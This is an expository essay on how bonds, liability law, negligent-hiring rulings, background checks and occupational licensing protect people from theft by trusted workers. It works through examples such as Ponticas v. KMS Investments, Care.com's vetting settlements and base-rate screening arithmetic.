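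Recourse is the main difference between a bond and ordinary insurance. An insurer that pays for a house after an electrical fire usually has nobody to pursue, and it expects to cover such claims from premiums. When a surety pays one person for another's misconduct, the wrongdoer still owes the money. The surety may also hold collateral or an outsider's promise to repay it. *Surety Rate-Making*, a paper on how companies price bonds, therefore discusses a theory that treats the premium as a service charge. That theory suits a builder's bond better than a cashier's, because the builder may have assets. Penniman accordingly treated ordinary honesty bonds as insurance, for which the company expects an average loss and charges enough to cover it.

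Both sureties and insurers need the protected party to stay careful. Lafrentz thought almost every theft he saw resulted from an obvious lapse in supervising the accounts. A bookkeeper at one coal company stole about $80,000 through roughly 250 separate thefts, and nobody noticed for over a year even though she had endorsed the cheques and paid them into her own account. Modern insurers try to prevent such lapses by attaching conditions to their policies. Ecclesiastical's *Fidelity Guarantee guidance note* warns that the insurer may decline a claim if the policyholder has not met the policy's minimum standard of control.

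### A house-cleaning bond

Householders today are most likely to come across these bonds when a cleaning company advertises itself as "bonded". BOSS Bonds' *Types of employee theft* describes the usual product, a business service bond. The cleaning company buys the bond, and a client, who may never have read it, can claim on it if one of the company's employees steals from the client's home.

The word "bonded" can mislead clients into thinking that the surety has vetted a company's cleaners. Sureties of Penniman's day looked into ten years of an applicant's life. Old Republic Surety's *Fidelity Bonds Good for Employers and an Insurance Agency's Bottom Line* tells insurance agents that they can get a business service bond immediately by entering only the employer's details online, which leaves no time to investigate the cleaners. The bond is therefore not evidence that the staff were vetted,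 though the cleaning company may have vetted them carefully itself.

Suppose a client finds that a $2,000 bracelet is missing after a cleaner's visit. The client reports the loss to the cleaning company, the police and the surety, and shows what the bracelet was worth. Proving that the cleaner took it is harder. Many business service bonds contain a **conviction clause**, under which the surety pays only after the employee is convicted of the theft. The client then depends on the police to find enough evidence and on a prosecutor to bring the case. If the cleaner leaves the country or the prosecutor drops the charge, the surety pays nothing, even if the cleaner almost certainly took the bracelet.

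If one theft in ten ends in a conviction, the bond is worth an average of $200 to the owner of a stolen $2,000 bracelet. A trial can take months or years, which lowers the bond's value further.

Sureties have a good reason for the clause. People mislay jewellery, and a dishonest client could hide a bracelet and claim for it. A surety that charges a low premium cannot afford to investigate every such claim, so it keeps bonds cheap by leaving that work to the criminal courts. Fitzpatrick and Buse argue that honest customers have an interest in resisting unjust claims, because these eventually raise everybody's premiums.

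A conviction clause works badly, however, for victims who would rather not prosecute, because they give up any payment from the surety. A New Zealand newspaper complained in *Commercial Morality* (1887) about the directors of a Wellington finance company whose manager had embezzled a large sum. The directors took money from his friends, let him go, and told shareholders that an expensive private prosecution would waste more money. A householder might similarly prefer to get the bracelet back and never see the cleaner again.

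Employers who insure themselves usually get better terms. Widger (2019), an accountant writing for insurers, describes the standard British policy as covering direct loss from "any fraud or dishonest act by any employee". The employer must prove the dishonesty but need not wait for a criminal court to rule. Anyone who hires a bonded cleaning company should therefore ask whether the surety will pay without a conviction, what the limit is, and whether the bond covers the owner as well as the staff.

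### When a bond deters theft

Gary Becker and George Stigler worked out the economics of bonding in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974), a paper about how to keep police and other officials honest. The basic condition is simple. Let *G* be the gain from stealing, *p* the chance of detection and *F* what the thief forfeits if caught. Stealing does not pay if

*G* < *p* × *F*.

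This assumes that the thief keeps the gain either way and cares only about the average result in money.

If a cleaner could take a $2,000 bracelet with a 25% chance of getting caught, the forfeit has to exceed $2,000 / 0.25 = $8,000 to deter the theft. If the chance is only 5%, the forfeit has to exceed $40,000. The penalty for a theft that is hard to detect therefore has to be many times the sum at risk.

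Becker and Stigler proposed that officials post their own bonds. A new recruit would pay an entrance fee, receive extra salary roughly equal to the interest on it and, after an honest career, get a pension worth about as much as the fee. At 5% interest, an honest official who paid in $8,000 would receive $400 a year and eventually the $8,000 back, losing almost nothing. A dishonest official would risk losing the whole sum.

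Few cleaners have $8,000 to hand over, and those who do might worry that the employer would invent a theft to keep it. Later economists noticed that a good wage can serve the same purpose as a bond without requiring the worker to have savings. *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (1984), by Carl Shapiro and Joseph Stiglitz, analyses firms that pay more than the going rate so that workers have something to lose if they are dismissed. A cleaner who earns $2 an hour more than she could elsewhere, works 1,000 hours a year and expects to stay for four more years would lose $8,000 if she were dismissed.

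The condition seems to imply that employers could save money by raising *F* and hardly checking on anyone. However, in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* (1989), William Dickens, Lawrence Katz, Kevin Lang and Lawrence Summers pointed out that real firms spend heavily on monitoring. Something evidently stops firms from relying on large forfeits instead, plausibly workers' lack of savings or their distrust of employers.

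A surety company solves the problem of workers having too little savings, but it removes much of the deterrent. Suppose the cleaner has $500 in savings and would lose $3,000 in future earnings if she were dismissed. Her forfeit is $3,500, and a quarter of that is $875, so a $2,000 theft pays. Her employer now buys a $10,000 bond. If she steals the bracelet, the surety pays the client $2,000 and pursues her for it, but it can collect only the same $500 that the client could have sued her for. Her forfeit is still $3,500, and even a $1 million bond would not change it. A bond that a company posted for an AI agent would have the same weakness as a deterrent, because the agent has no savings at all.

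The Guarantee Society's critics had a reasonable argument about moral security, because a clerk whose father had signed for him risked his family's savings and goodwill, while a clerk with a company bond risked mainly his job and reputation.

Sureties can make up for some of this. If they share records or ask about past claims, a thief may be unable to get another bond. If that costs her another $5,000 in future earnings, her forfeit rises to $8,500. A quarter of that is $2,125, so the theft no longer pays. A surety can also raise the chance of detection by insisting on regular audits. But insurance can also lower it, because an employer who expects to be repaid has less reason to check. Francis describes a Victorian company that insured traders against bad debts and paid only 90% of each loss, partly to keep them careful.

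*Light Fingers and Visible Hands* found that nineteenth-century employees who stole rarely took the maximum they could reach, and that most took what they needed. This does not quite fit the formula, which suggests that anyone who gains by stealing should gain more by taking more, unless a larger theft is easier to spot or brings a heavier penalty. The insurers' books also show that, after exposure, these employees died by suicide at more than fifty times the normal rate. For some of them, disgrace was clearly far worse than losing any sum a surety could recover. They may not have foreseen it, in which case even a very large penalty would have done little to deter them.

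### Bonds that the law still requires

Private employers can decide for themselves whether a bond is worth the premium. The law sometimes requires a bond on behalf of people who cannot make that decision because they are too ill or disabled to manage their own money.

In England and Wales, the Court of Protection can appoint a **deputy** to manage the finances of someone who lacks the mental capacity to do so. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows the court to demand security from the deputy, usually a bond from a surety company. In *Baker v H* (2009), the court considered how large the bond should be, which depends on factors such as how much money the deputy can reach, how long a theft might go unnoticed, and whether other insurance would cover it. The deputy can pay the premium out of the protected person's money, so the person at risk normally bears the cost.

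A deputy's bond suits its purpose better than a typical cleaning bond. If the deputy misuses the money, the court can order the surety to pay without waiting for a conviction, and the surety can then pursue the deputy. The court used this power in *Re Meek* (2014), after two deputies had made large unauthorised gifts from an elderly widow's estate, including many to themselves.

People can avoid the need for a deputy by signing a **lasting power of attorney** while they still have capacity, which lets them choose who will manage their money later. The attorney may have much the same access as a deputy but does not have to provide a bond. Denzil Lush, a former senior judge of the Court of Protection, said in 2017 that he would never sign a lasting power of attorney. He preferred deputies because they had to post a bond and submit accounts.

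His opinion deserves weight because he had dealt with thousands of disputes over powers of attorney, but that work mostly showed him the ones that went wrong. Powers of attorney also cost less and let the signer choose someone they know. They rely once more on a friend's character, though this time no one else promises to pay if the friend steals. The comparison would be much easier to judge with figures on the share of money that deputies and attorneys each misuse.

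The United States makes a similar distinction for Social Security benefits. When someone cannot manage their benefits, the Social Security Administration pays them to a **representative payee**, who must spend the money on that person's needs. Most payees are unpaid relatives and need no bond. A 2004 law requires non-governmental organisations that charge a fee for this work to be bonded, and also to be licensed if their state offers a licence. The law also requires the Administration to repay benefits that an organisation misuses, so the victims do not have to rely on the bond.

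Theft by payees is hard to measure. *Improving the Social Security Representative Payee Program* (2007), a report by a National Academies committee, estimated that about 0.2% of smaller payees (a group that excluded organisations that charge fees) misused benefits, while the official figure was below 0.01%. If the two figures measured the same thing, the authorities were detecting at most one case in twenty. At that rate, stealing $1,000 would be profitable on average unless the payee stood to lose more than $20,000 if caught.

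## Court rules on who pays for a trusted person's wrongs

A bond helps only if someone arranged it before the theft. Otherwise the victim has to sue, and by then the thief has often spent the money. So courts have had to decide when a victim can recover from whoever gave the thief access, such as a master, an employer or a landlord.

### The fund a Roman slave traded with

Rich Romans ran banks, shops and workshops through slaves. Slaves could not legally own property or owe debts, so a merchant who sold a slave wine on credit could sue only the master. The master could limit his losses by giving the slave a **peculium**, a fund of money or goods to manage separately. The jurist Tubero defined it as what the slave keeps apart from the master's accounts with the master's permission, minus anything the slave owes the master (translated in Scott, 1932, *The Digest or Pandects*). The master normally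 had to pay for the slave's purchases only up to the value of this fund, unless he had ordered them himself.

Suppose the fund holds 10,000 sesterces, and the slave owes 4,000 to his master and 9,000 to a wine merchant. The master's 4,000 comes off first, so the merchant can recover at most 6,000. A master who knew the slave was trading with the fund lost this priority. According to the second-century jurist Gaius's *Institutes of Roman Law*, he had to share the trading capital with the other creditors in proportion to their claims. If the whole fund was trading capital, the merchant would get 9/13 of it, or about 6,900.

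The master also had to repay in full whatever had benefited him. In Gaius's example, a slave borrows 10,000 sesterces, pays 5,000 of it to his master's creditor and spends the rest on something else. The master owes the lender all of the 5,000 that paid his own debt, but he owes the other 5,000 only up to the amount in the fund.

In Roman law, if a slave committed theft or assault, the master could either pay damages or hand the slave over to the victim. This limit on the master's liability was harsher on the slave. Gaius thought it unjust for the master to lose more than the slave himself.

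Zwalve (2002), in *Callistus' Case*, compares the peculium to a modern company, whose shareholders risk only what they put in. Other historians dispute the comparison. Abatino and Dari-Mattiacci (2020), in *Agency Problems and Organizational Costs in Slave-Run Businesses*, note that most of the evidence concerns small or medium businesses and suggest that trouble borrowing money was one reason these did not grow. That seems likely, because the master's claims usually ranked ahead of the lenders'. The cap on the master's liability left the rest of the loss with people who had dealt with his slave.

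### Acts that the principal never allowed

A master who put a slave in charge of the master's own shop owed the shop's debts in full. According to the jurists, in Scott's translation, the job the master had given determined which debts belonged to the shop. If he appointed someone to buy goods and that person sold some instead, the sale did not bind him. Lawyers now use the term **actual authority** for the power that a principal has really given.

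But customers cannot see a principal's private instructions. A Roman owner who didn't want customers to deal with his manager had to post a legible notice in front of the shop, in Greek or Latin depending on the neighbourhood. Customers could not use being unable to read as an excuse, but the owner became liable again if rain or age destroyed the notice.

Zwalve describes a master who appointed a slave to lend money on security. The slave took on other financial business, ran up debts and fled with the cash. The emperor Severus's legal advisers thought that the master owed nothing, since he had authorised only secured loans. Severus overruled them, in Zwalve's reading because the master had let the unauthorised business go on for a considerable time.

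Modern law calls this **apparent authority**. If the principal's own words or conduct reasonably lead an outsider to believe the delegate has permission, the principal must honour the deal, even if he had forbidden it. Suppose a householder has paid the grocer for everything her housekeeper ordered over five years, and then privately tells the housekeeper to spend no more than £100 at a time. If the housekeeper then orders £300 of wine, the grocer can collect the full amount from the householder, who can try to recover her loss from the housekeeper. A stranger who merely claims to be the housekeeper does not bind the householder, because the householder has done nothing to make the claim believable.

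This seems a sensible way to assign the loss, because the householder could have prevented it with one phone call to the grocer, while the grocer would have had to check every order.

### Vicarious liability and the control test

A person's authority to act for someone else determines who owes money under a contract, but a different rule covers theft and carelessness. If an undertaker's slave robbed a corpse while preparing it for burial, the Roman jurist Labeo would have allowed a claim against the undertaker similar to the one for a shop's debts. Under the modern doctrine of **vicarious liability**, an employer must pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

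The English Court of Appeal applied a similar idea in Morris v C W Martin & Sons (1965). A furrier had sent a customer's mink stole to a cleaning company, and the employee whose job was to clean it took it for himself. The company had to pay, although it had no reason to suspect him, because it had entrusted the fur to him. If an employee with no responsibility for the fur had taken it, the company would have been liable only if it had been careless itself, because a job that merely gives someone the opportunity to steal is not enough to make the employer liable.

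Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gives a reason to make employers pay for harm their workers cause. An employer usually has more money than the worker and can often control how the worker behaves, so the threat of a lawsuit may lead the employer to reduce the risk.

Under an older test, courts also used control to decide who was a **servant**, the legal word for an employee. A worker was a servant if the master could tell them how to do the work as well as what to do. An independent contractor promised a result and chose the method, and the customer was generally not liable for the contractor's mistakes. Under this test, a live-in nanny who takes instructions all day is a servant. A self-employed cleaner who brings her own equipment and decides how to use it probably isn't, so if she floods the flat below, the neighbour may be able to claim compensation only from her.

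The test worked badly for skilled workers. No hospital governor could tell a surgeon how to operate, and for a time this helped English hospitals avoid paying for doctors' mistakes. In 1951 the Court of Appeal held a hospital liable for its salaried medical staff anyway. Courts now also consider factors such as who supplies the tools, who bears the risk of loss and how far the worker is part of the business.

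### Negligent hiring

Vicarious liability often does not cover a violent crime unrelated to the work. The victim may still have a claim for **negligent hiring**, which is an employer's own fault in giving a job with access to someone it should have known was dangerous. American courts developed much of this law in cases about workers who could enter other people's homes.

An early case is *Kendall v. Gore Properties* (1956), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The manager of an apartment building saw a man cleaning paint brushes outside an Air Force building and offered him extra work. The manager asked for no references and did not call the man's commanding officer. About two weeks later he sent the man, after hours and unsupervised, to paint the apartment of a woman who lived alone. The painter strangled her there the next day.

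The trial judge ended the case in the landlord's favour, reasoning that nothing had warned the landlord about the painter's mental state. The D.C. Circuit reversed because that decision would have rewarded a landlord for refusing to find anything out. It said that slight care might be enough when hiring a "yard man" who would not ordinarily enter a tenant's apartment, but that this job called for much more. The court left a new jury to decide whether the landlord was negligent. It also did not settle whether the painter ever had a key, which the manager had denied in one statement and half-admitted in another.

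The court contrasted this with an older case, Argonne Apartment House Co. v. Garrison (1930). The building's treasurer had required written references for a new worker, and a manager had watched him for several days. The worker then stole jewellery from a tenant's bedroom. His employer was not liable because it had taken reasonable care.

The leading case about people trusted with keys is the Supreme Court of Minnesota's *Ponticas v. KMS Investments* (1983). In the summer of 1978, Skyline Builders needed a resident manager for an apartment complex, and Dennis Graffice applied with his wife. The form asked whether he had ever been convicted of a crime, and he wrote "traffic tickets". He was on parole after convictions in Colorado for armed robbery and burglary. His two references, listed without telephone numbers, were his mother and sister, and nobody contacted them.

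Skyline ran a credit report and checked with a car wash and an apartment owner who had employed Graffice briefly. It first chose another couple. When they withdrew, Skyline called the Graffices, gave them 20 minutes to decide and hired them without further checks. Graffice received a passkey to all 198 apartments.

On 8 September he came to look at Stephanie Ponticas's broken refrigerator and learned that her husband was away for the week. Two nights later he raped her at knifepoint in her apartment. She and her husband sued the owner and Skyline, and a jury found both defendants negligent.

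The state's Supreme Court upheld the verdict. It held that an employer must take reasonable care in hiring anyone who, because of the job, may threaten members of the public. The tenant had met Graffice only because of his job, and the defendants benefited from having him there to deal with tenants' complaints. The court said the amount of checking should depend on the harm an unfit employee could do. A gardener or production-line worker might need very little. An employer who gives an employee a passkey to people's homes must first investigate whether that person is competent and reliable.

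The court held that an employer who has made adequate inquiries and has good reason to think an applicant reliable need not also check for a criminal record. The judges worried that requiring a check for every such job would keep people with criminal records out of work. But Skyline had ignored several warnings, including five years with almost no work history and an early discharge from the Army, and the jury could reasonably conclude that these called for further investigation.

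A record check might have failed anyway. In 1978 the state's crime bureau would not have released Graffice's record to an employer. A private investigator might have missed the Colorado convictions because Graffice had not listed an address there. The state's corrections department would have revealed his parole, but Skyline did not know it could ask. The court said a genuine attempt would have helped the defence even if it had failed. Employers therefore have to make a reasonable effort, which is more achievable than being right about everyone they hire.

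Two judges dissented. Justice Scott thought that failing to check someone's record does not make it foreseeable that he will commit rape, and pointed out that Graffice had no record of sexual offences. The majority had answered that a history of violence made some violent crime foreseeable, whatever its form. Scott also feared that employers would stop giving former prisoners a chance. This is a serious drawback, and the majority's refusal to require record checks may do little to reduce it, because employers who want to avoid lawsuits will probably check anyway and reject anyone with a conviction.

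The duty can also arise after hiring. The Minnesota judges cited a Florida case, Williams v. Feather Sound (1980), in which an employer moved a man to indoor work after only three weeks on the job and gave him access to the passkeys for its townhouses. The Florida court said the employer should have looked into his background first.

Negligent hiring and vicarious liability complement each other. A cleaning company that chooses its staff with great care may still have to pay when a cleaner breaks a vase on the job, but it has a good defence if the cleaner returns at midnight and attacks the client. Liability for negligent hiring gives employers a reason to vet people, but the law on references makes vetting harder by giving former employers reasons to say little.

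### Duties of someone who holds another's money

The principal can also be the victim. A person who manages someone else's money normally owes the owner **fiduciary duties**, which are legal duties to act loyally and carefully in the owner's interest. English lawyers tend to use "fiduciary" only for the duty of loyalty, but a person in this position usually owes all four duties below. In the examples, a nephew pays his elderly aunt's bills from her bank account.

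| Duty | What it requires | What it forbids the nephew to do |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit, and avoid undisclosed conflicts of interest | Hire his own building firm for her roof without her informed consent, or keep a secret commission from her insurer |
| Care | Use reasonable diligence and skill | Ignore the heating bill until the company cuts her off |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Sell her shares after she has told him to keep them |
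| Account | Keep records, keep the money separate and hand over what is due | Pay her pension into his own account, or refuse to show her the statements |

Loyalty is the strictest of these duties. In Keech v Sandford (1726), a trustee held the lease of a London-area market for a child. When the lease ran out, the landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took a new lease for himself. The court made him hold it for the child and hand over the profits. The child had arguably lost nothing, but the judge feared that if trustees could keep such leases, they would have less reason to try to renew them for the people they served.

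Having to give up the profit is a weak deterrent on its own. If the nephew takes a secret commission of £1,000 and has a 20% chance of getting caught, he still keeps £800 on average. The duty to account makes him easier to catch. An aunt who can see every payment is much more likely to notice that the roof cost twice what her neighbour paid, if she or someone else reads the statements.

### When the wrongdoer cannot pay

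All these claims are worth only as much as the defendant can pay. Lawyers call someone **judgment-proof** if they cannot pay everything a court might order. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that a person with $30,000 would lose no more money to a $100,000 liability than to a $30,000 one.

Suppose a house-sitter has $5,000 in savings and a 1% chance of causing a $200,000 fire. A safer heater costing $300 would halve that chance, cutting the expected damage from $2,000 to $1,000, so it is well worth buying. But she can lose only her savings, so the heater would cut her own expected payment from $50 to $25. If she cares only about money, she won't spend $300 to save $25.

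The result also depends on the legal rule. Under **strict liability**, where she pays for any fire she causes, the heater only halves her expected payment, so it is worth buying only if she has more than $60,000 at stake. Under a negligence rule, she owes nothing if she has taken proper care. If buying the heater counts as proper care, it removes her whole expected payment and is worth buying once she has more than $30,000 at stake. Shavell notes that negligence rules reduce the problem, but they do not help when someone has only $5,000.

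She is also unlikely to buy insurance voluntarily. If the 1% risk is annual, a $200,000 policy priced at the expected loss would cost her $2,000 a year. Almost all of that premium would cover damage she could never have paid for. This is the main economic argument for making insurance compulsory, as most American states do for car owners.

Compulsory cover can correct her incentives if the insurer can see what she does. If the insurer charges $2,000 without the safer heater and $1,000 with it, spending $300 on the heater saves her $1,000 in premium. But suppose the precaution is staying awake while the fire is lit, which no insurer can check. She then pays the same premium either way and no longer risks her own savings, so she has even less reason to be careful than before. Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) shows that requiring cover in such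 cases can do more harm than good.

An alternative is to let only people with enough money do the job. A rule that house-sitters must have $200,000 in assets would exclude nearly all of them, including many who would be willing to pay for the risk they create. Compulsory insurance excludes fewer people, though some could not afford the premium. For this reason, Shavell finds the best amount of compulsory cover may be less than the full harm.

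Covering theft usually requires a bond instead, because ordinary liability insurance does not cover a policyholder's own deliberate crimes. A compulsory fidelity bond guarantees the victim some money even if the thief has none, but, like the cleaner's bond, it may do little to deter theft.

Lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims, even when there is enough money to pay them. Shavell cites a 2002 survey of the American system in which victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, with much of the rest going to lawyers. He suggests that the best justification for compulsory cover may therefore be its effect on behaviour.

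## Criminal-record checks, licences and online reviews

Employers can now get criminal records much more easily than in 1978, when Skyline hired Dennis Graffice. *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks* (Blumstein and Nakamura, 2009) reports that American state archives held over 71 million criminal histories by the end of 2003, about 90% of them in electronic form. Private companies collected records from courts and police forces and sold them to employers. In a 2004 survey, 80% of large American employers said they ran criminal checks on the people they planned to hire. Many feared being sued for negligent hiring, and the law required checks for some jobs with children or elderly people.

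Websites began to match householders with sitters, cleaners, tradespeople and drivers, much as Fielding's register office had matched masters with servants, but on a far larger scale. The websites' staff had not met most of these workers, so they relied on record checks, licences and customers' reviews.

### What a record check covers

A **name-based check** searches court or police records for an applicant's name and date of birth. It is cheap and quick, but it can miss someone who has changed their name, or confuse an honest applicant with a criminal of the same name. A **fingerprint check** compares the applicant's prints with those that police took at earlier arrests, so a false name doesn't help. Both find only people already known to the police or courts. One young woman, dismissed by a telegraph company for theft, changed her name and robbed it again. Neither check would have stopped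 her if the company never reported the first theft.

A check can also miss a conviction because it searches the wrong records. Care.com, a website for finding nannies and carers, approved a nanny with a history of fraud convictions. In 2013 she stole nearly $300,000 from a client's bank account, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The company later settled a case in which Massachusetts accused it of misleading customers who had paid extra for a more thorough check. According to Boston 25 News' *Care.com to pay $480k settlement after allegations of misleading families*, Care.com had promised to review criminal records from wherever a carer had lived in the past seven years, but in Massachusetts it searched only Superior Court records and left out the district courts, which handle most misdemeanours. Care.com disputed the accusation.

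Care.com paid another $1 million in 2020 to settle a California case about its checks and automatic renewals. The Marin County District Attorney (2020) alleged that the company had falsely claimed to search a national sex-offender register that only law enforcement can use. The FTC (2024), the main US consumer-protection agency, later brought a case against Care.com over inflated job numbers, pay claims and cancellations, not vetting.

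Sometimes a company's background check leaves out the person who enters the home. HomeAdvisor, a website for finding plumbers, painters and builders, advertised from 2014 to 2018 that its "pros" had passed background checks. With minor exceptions, it had checked only the businesses and their owners, not the employees who went into people's homes. It agreed to pay $6.82 million, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *District Attorney Brooke Jenkins Announces a $6.82 Million Settlement and Permanent Injunction* (2023). "Background-checked" can therefore mislead a householder in the same way as "bonded". It helps to ask whom the company checked, in which records and how far back.

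For some jobs the government does the checking itself. California licenses locksmiths, registers security guards and fingerprints both. In Britain most guards who work under contract need a licence, which involves a criminal-record check by a public body, but anyone can set up as a locksmith. American states are particularly strict about carers. Blair and Chung (2018), in *Job Market Signaling through Occupational Licensing*, found that 48 states restrict people with felony convictions from working as nursing aides.

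### Drivers who passed one check and failed another

Massachusetts provided an unusual comparison between a company's check and a government's. A 2016 law required Uber and Lyft drivers to pass the company's check and then a separate one by the state. In the first round, which ended in April 2017, the state refused 8,206 of 70,789 applications (11.6%) from drivers the companies had already passed, according to figures in CommonWealth Beacon.

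The reasons for refusal included violent crime in 958 cases, sexual abuse or exploitation in 352, and sex-offender registration in 51. Most were less alarming. A suspended driving licence accounted for 1,640 refusals, and CBS News' *Thousands fail background checks for Uber, Lyft* reports that the largest group had suspended licences, less than three years' driving experience or several serious driving offences.

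Some of the gap arose because the companies looked back only seven years, while the state reviewed an applicant's whole life for driving offences, violent felonies and sexual abuse. Lyft said the law prevented its commercial checker from looking further back, according to International Business Times' *Uber, Lyft Drivers Fail Massachusetts Background Check Over DUIs And Other Offences*. That limit would explain why the checker missed a robbery from 1995, but it doesn't explain a licence that was under suspension at the time of the state's review, unless the suspension came after the company's check.

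The figures show only that the state applied a stricter standard, although a local mayor said they showed that the law was effective in keeping passengers safe. Finding out whether passengers became safer would require comparing assaults and crashes before and after the law, or looking at how the refused drivers had behaved. Many of them had already been driving, so the companies' complaint records might have shown whether they caused more trouble than other drivers.

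Most refused drivers could not overturn the decision, even if they had only minor traffic violations or a court had dismissed the case against them, according to a Boston Globe report quoted in Lawyers for Civil Rights' *Rejected Ride-Hailing Drivers Have Little Recourse in Mass*. By September 2017, after pressure from businesses and criminal-justice campaigners, Massachusetts was revising some of the requirements.

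### How long an old arrest matters

Uber called the state's unlimited look-back unfair, but there was little evidence for its own seven-year limit either. Blumstein and Nakamura note that seven years is a common cut-off, perhaps because five seems too short and ten too long. They tried to measure how long a person must stay out of trouble before an old arrest stops being informative.

They used New York's records of more than 88,000 people whose first adult arrest was in 1980, and followed them for up to 27 years. For each year *t* after the first arrest they calculated the **hazard**, the chance that someone with no new arrest so far would get one that year:

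*h*(*t*) = (people with a new arrest in year *t*) / (people with no new arrest before year *t*).

Suppose that 600 people have stayed clean for five years and police arrest 60 of them during the next one. The hazard for that year is 60 / 600, or 10%. In the New York data it fell steadily over time. Blumstein and Nakamura then found the point at which it dropped to the arrest rate of all New Yorkers of the same age:

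| First arrest | Aged 16 | Aged 18 | Aged 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 8.5 years | 7.7 years | 4.4 years |
| Burglary | 4.9 years | 3.8 years | 3.2 years |
| Aggravated assault | 4.9 years | 4.3 years | 3.3 years |

A single seven-year cut-off would therefore be too long for most of these groups and slightly too short for teenage robbers. A lifetime ban looks even harder to defend on this measure.

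But matching the general public is a fairly low standard. The public includes people arrested last month, and its arrest rate includes repeat arrests of the same person. At the crossing points in the table, the risk of arrest was still about 9–10% a year. An employer with several applicants would probably prefer to compare them with people who have never been arrested, which makes the wait longer.

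The risk for people with an old arrest fell close to that of people never arrested, but stayed slightly above it even after 20 years. How long someone must wait therefore depends on how much extra risk an employer will accept. If the employer accepts five more percentage points a year, an 18-year-old has to go 4.8 years without another arrest after a property crime and 8.0 years after a violent one. That allowance is generous, because people never arrested had a risk below 3% even at 16, the riskiest age. Blumstein and Nakamura say the wait could be as long as 25 years under stricter standards.

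The New York records also leave out arrests in other states, which makes all these waiting times somewhat too short. Many of the recorded arrests did not lead to a conviction, and Blumstein and Nakamura expect the wait to be longer for people who were convicted. However, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Potential for Redemption in Employment in an Era of Widespread Criminal Background* (2011), a follow-up with people first arrested in 1985 and 1990, and with records from Illinois and Florida, confirmed that the original estimates were reasonably accurate.

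A "new arrest" in this research can be for almost anything except drunk driving, so a hazard of 10% doesn't mean that one carer in ten would steal from a client. The type of the old offence helps a little in predicting the type of a new one. The follow-up found that people tended to repeat the same type of crime, especially violent crime, but this tendency also weakened with time.

The follow-up gives another reason to avoid a blanket ban on people with records. Black Americans were more than four times as likely as white Americans to have an arrest, but among people with a recent first arrest, Black people's risk of another was only about twice that of white people. After a long time without another arrest, the risks became similar. An employer who refuses everyone with a record therefore turns away many more Black applicants than the difference in risk justifies.

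Under Britain's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, people with certain convictions don't have to mention them to most employers after a set period. The exceptions include jobs with children or vulnerable adults.

### A screening example

Even a check that works as intended may make little difference if few applicants are dishonest. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a cleaning agency, and 1% of them would steal from a client. Suppose too that the check catches 30% of those people and wrongly refuses 5% of everyone else.

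| | Would steal | Would not steal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Refused | 30 | 495 | 525 |
| Hired | 70 | 9,405 | 9,475 |

Of the 9,475 people hired, 70 are thieves, or 0.74%. A client's chance of getting a thief has fallen from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 135. To achieve this, the agency has refused 495 honest people, more than 16 for each thief it kept out. Honest people make up 94% of the applicants it refused.

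The check produces so many mistakes because honest applicants outnumber thieves by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them means that many honest people are refused. Even if the check caught 60% of the thieves, 89% of the refused applicants would still be honest, though the share of thieves among those hired would fall to 0.42%. The check would do better in a group with a higher proportion of thieves. If 10% of the applicants would steal, the original check would refuse 300 thieves and 450 honest people.

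The 30% is invented, but there are good reasons to expect the real figure to be low. A first-time thief has no record of theft, and neither does one whose past employers never noticed or decided not to prosecute. The honest people a check refuses might include those with very old convictions and those who share a name with someone who has a criminal record.

Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much a thief would take. At $30 per applicant, the agency spends $300,000 to keep out 30 thieves, or $10,000 each. That is worth paying if one of them would have emptied a client's bank account, as the Care.com nanny did, but not if each would have taken one $2,000 bracelet. This calculation also leaves out the harm to the 495 honest applicants the agency turns away. The agency has little reason to count that harm, since a robbed client may sue it for negligent hiring, while a wrongly refused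 cleaner usually has no comparable claim.

### What licences add

An occupational licence goes further than a check because it is illegal to do the job without the licence. The share of American workers who need a licence rose from roughly 5% in 1950 to 25% in 2013, according to *How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries*.

The argument for licences is that customers can't judge some kinds of work for themselves. A householder can see that the lights come on, but not whether the wiring behind the wall is safe. Requiring electricians to pass an exam sets a minimum standard, and the threat of losing their licence gives them a reason to keep to it. The argument against is that exams, fees and years of training keep people out of the trade, so those already in it face less competition and can charge more. Some customers who would have been happy with a cheaper, less qualified worker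 can no longer hire one.

Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied both arguments using data on over a million customer requests from a large American website for home services. A customer described a job, such as painting a room, and several professionals offered a price. The customer saw each professional's reviews next to their offer and, in some cases, a badge confirming that they had a licence.

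Professionals who choose to show a licence may be better in other ways, so simply comparing them with those who don't would be misleading. The website usually took several days to verify an uploaded licence, and the length of the delay was more or less random, so Farronato and colleagues could compare the same person's offers shortly before and after the badge appeared. The badge made no clear difference to the chance of getting hired, although an effect of about one percentage point is possible. Taken at face value, their largest estimate implies that customers value the badge about as much as a price cut from $200 to $197.

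The researchers also surveyed 5,219 people who had recently paid for home improvements. Half mentioned price among their top three reasons for choosing a professional, and fewer than 1% mentioned a licence. Customers may not care about licences, but NBER's *Consumers Value Reviews and Prices More Than They Do Licenses* (2020) notes that they may assume everyone offering to do the work follows the rules. If so, licensing law could be protecting customers who never think about it.

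Farronato and colleagues tested this by comparing states with stricter and looser rules for the same occupation. They scored how strict each state's requirements were, including fees, exams and experience. Oregon's rules for pest controllers were close to average, with two exams and $206 in fees. Rhode Island's rules for plumbers were about one standard deviation stricter, with two exams, $737 in fees and five years' experience. An increase of one standard deviation went with prices about 3% higher and slightly fewer offers per job. Customers in stricter states were no more likely to leave a five-star review or use the website again.

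The final version, Farronato and colleagues (2024), reached the same conclusion. Other research on online platforms mostly agrees. Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023) quotes a review of three earlier studies which found that licensing raised prices without improving customers' ratings or measured safety. Blair and Fisher's *Does Occupational Licensing Reduce Value Creation on Digital Platforms?* found, using 21 million observations from a home-services website, that professionals accepted fewer customer requests when the work required a licence.

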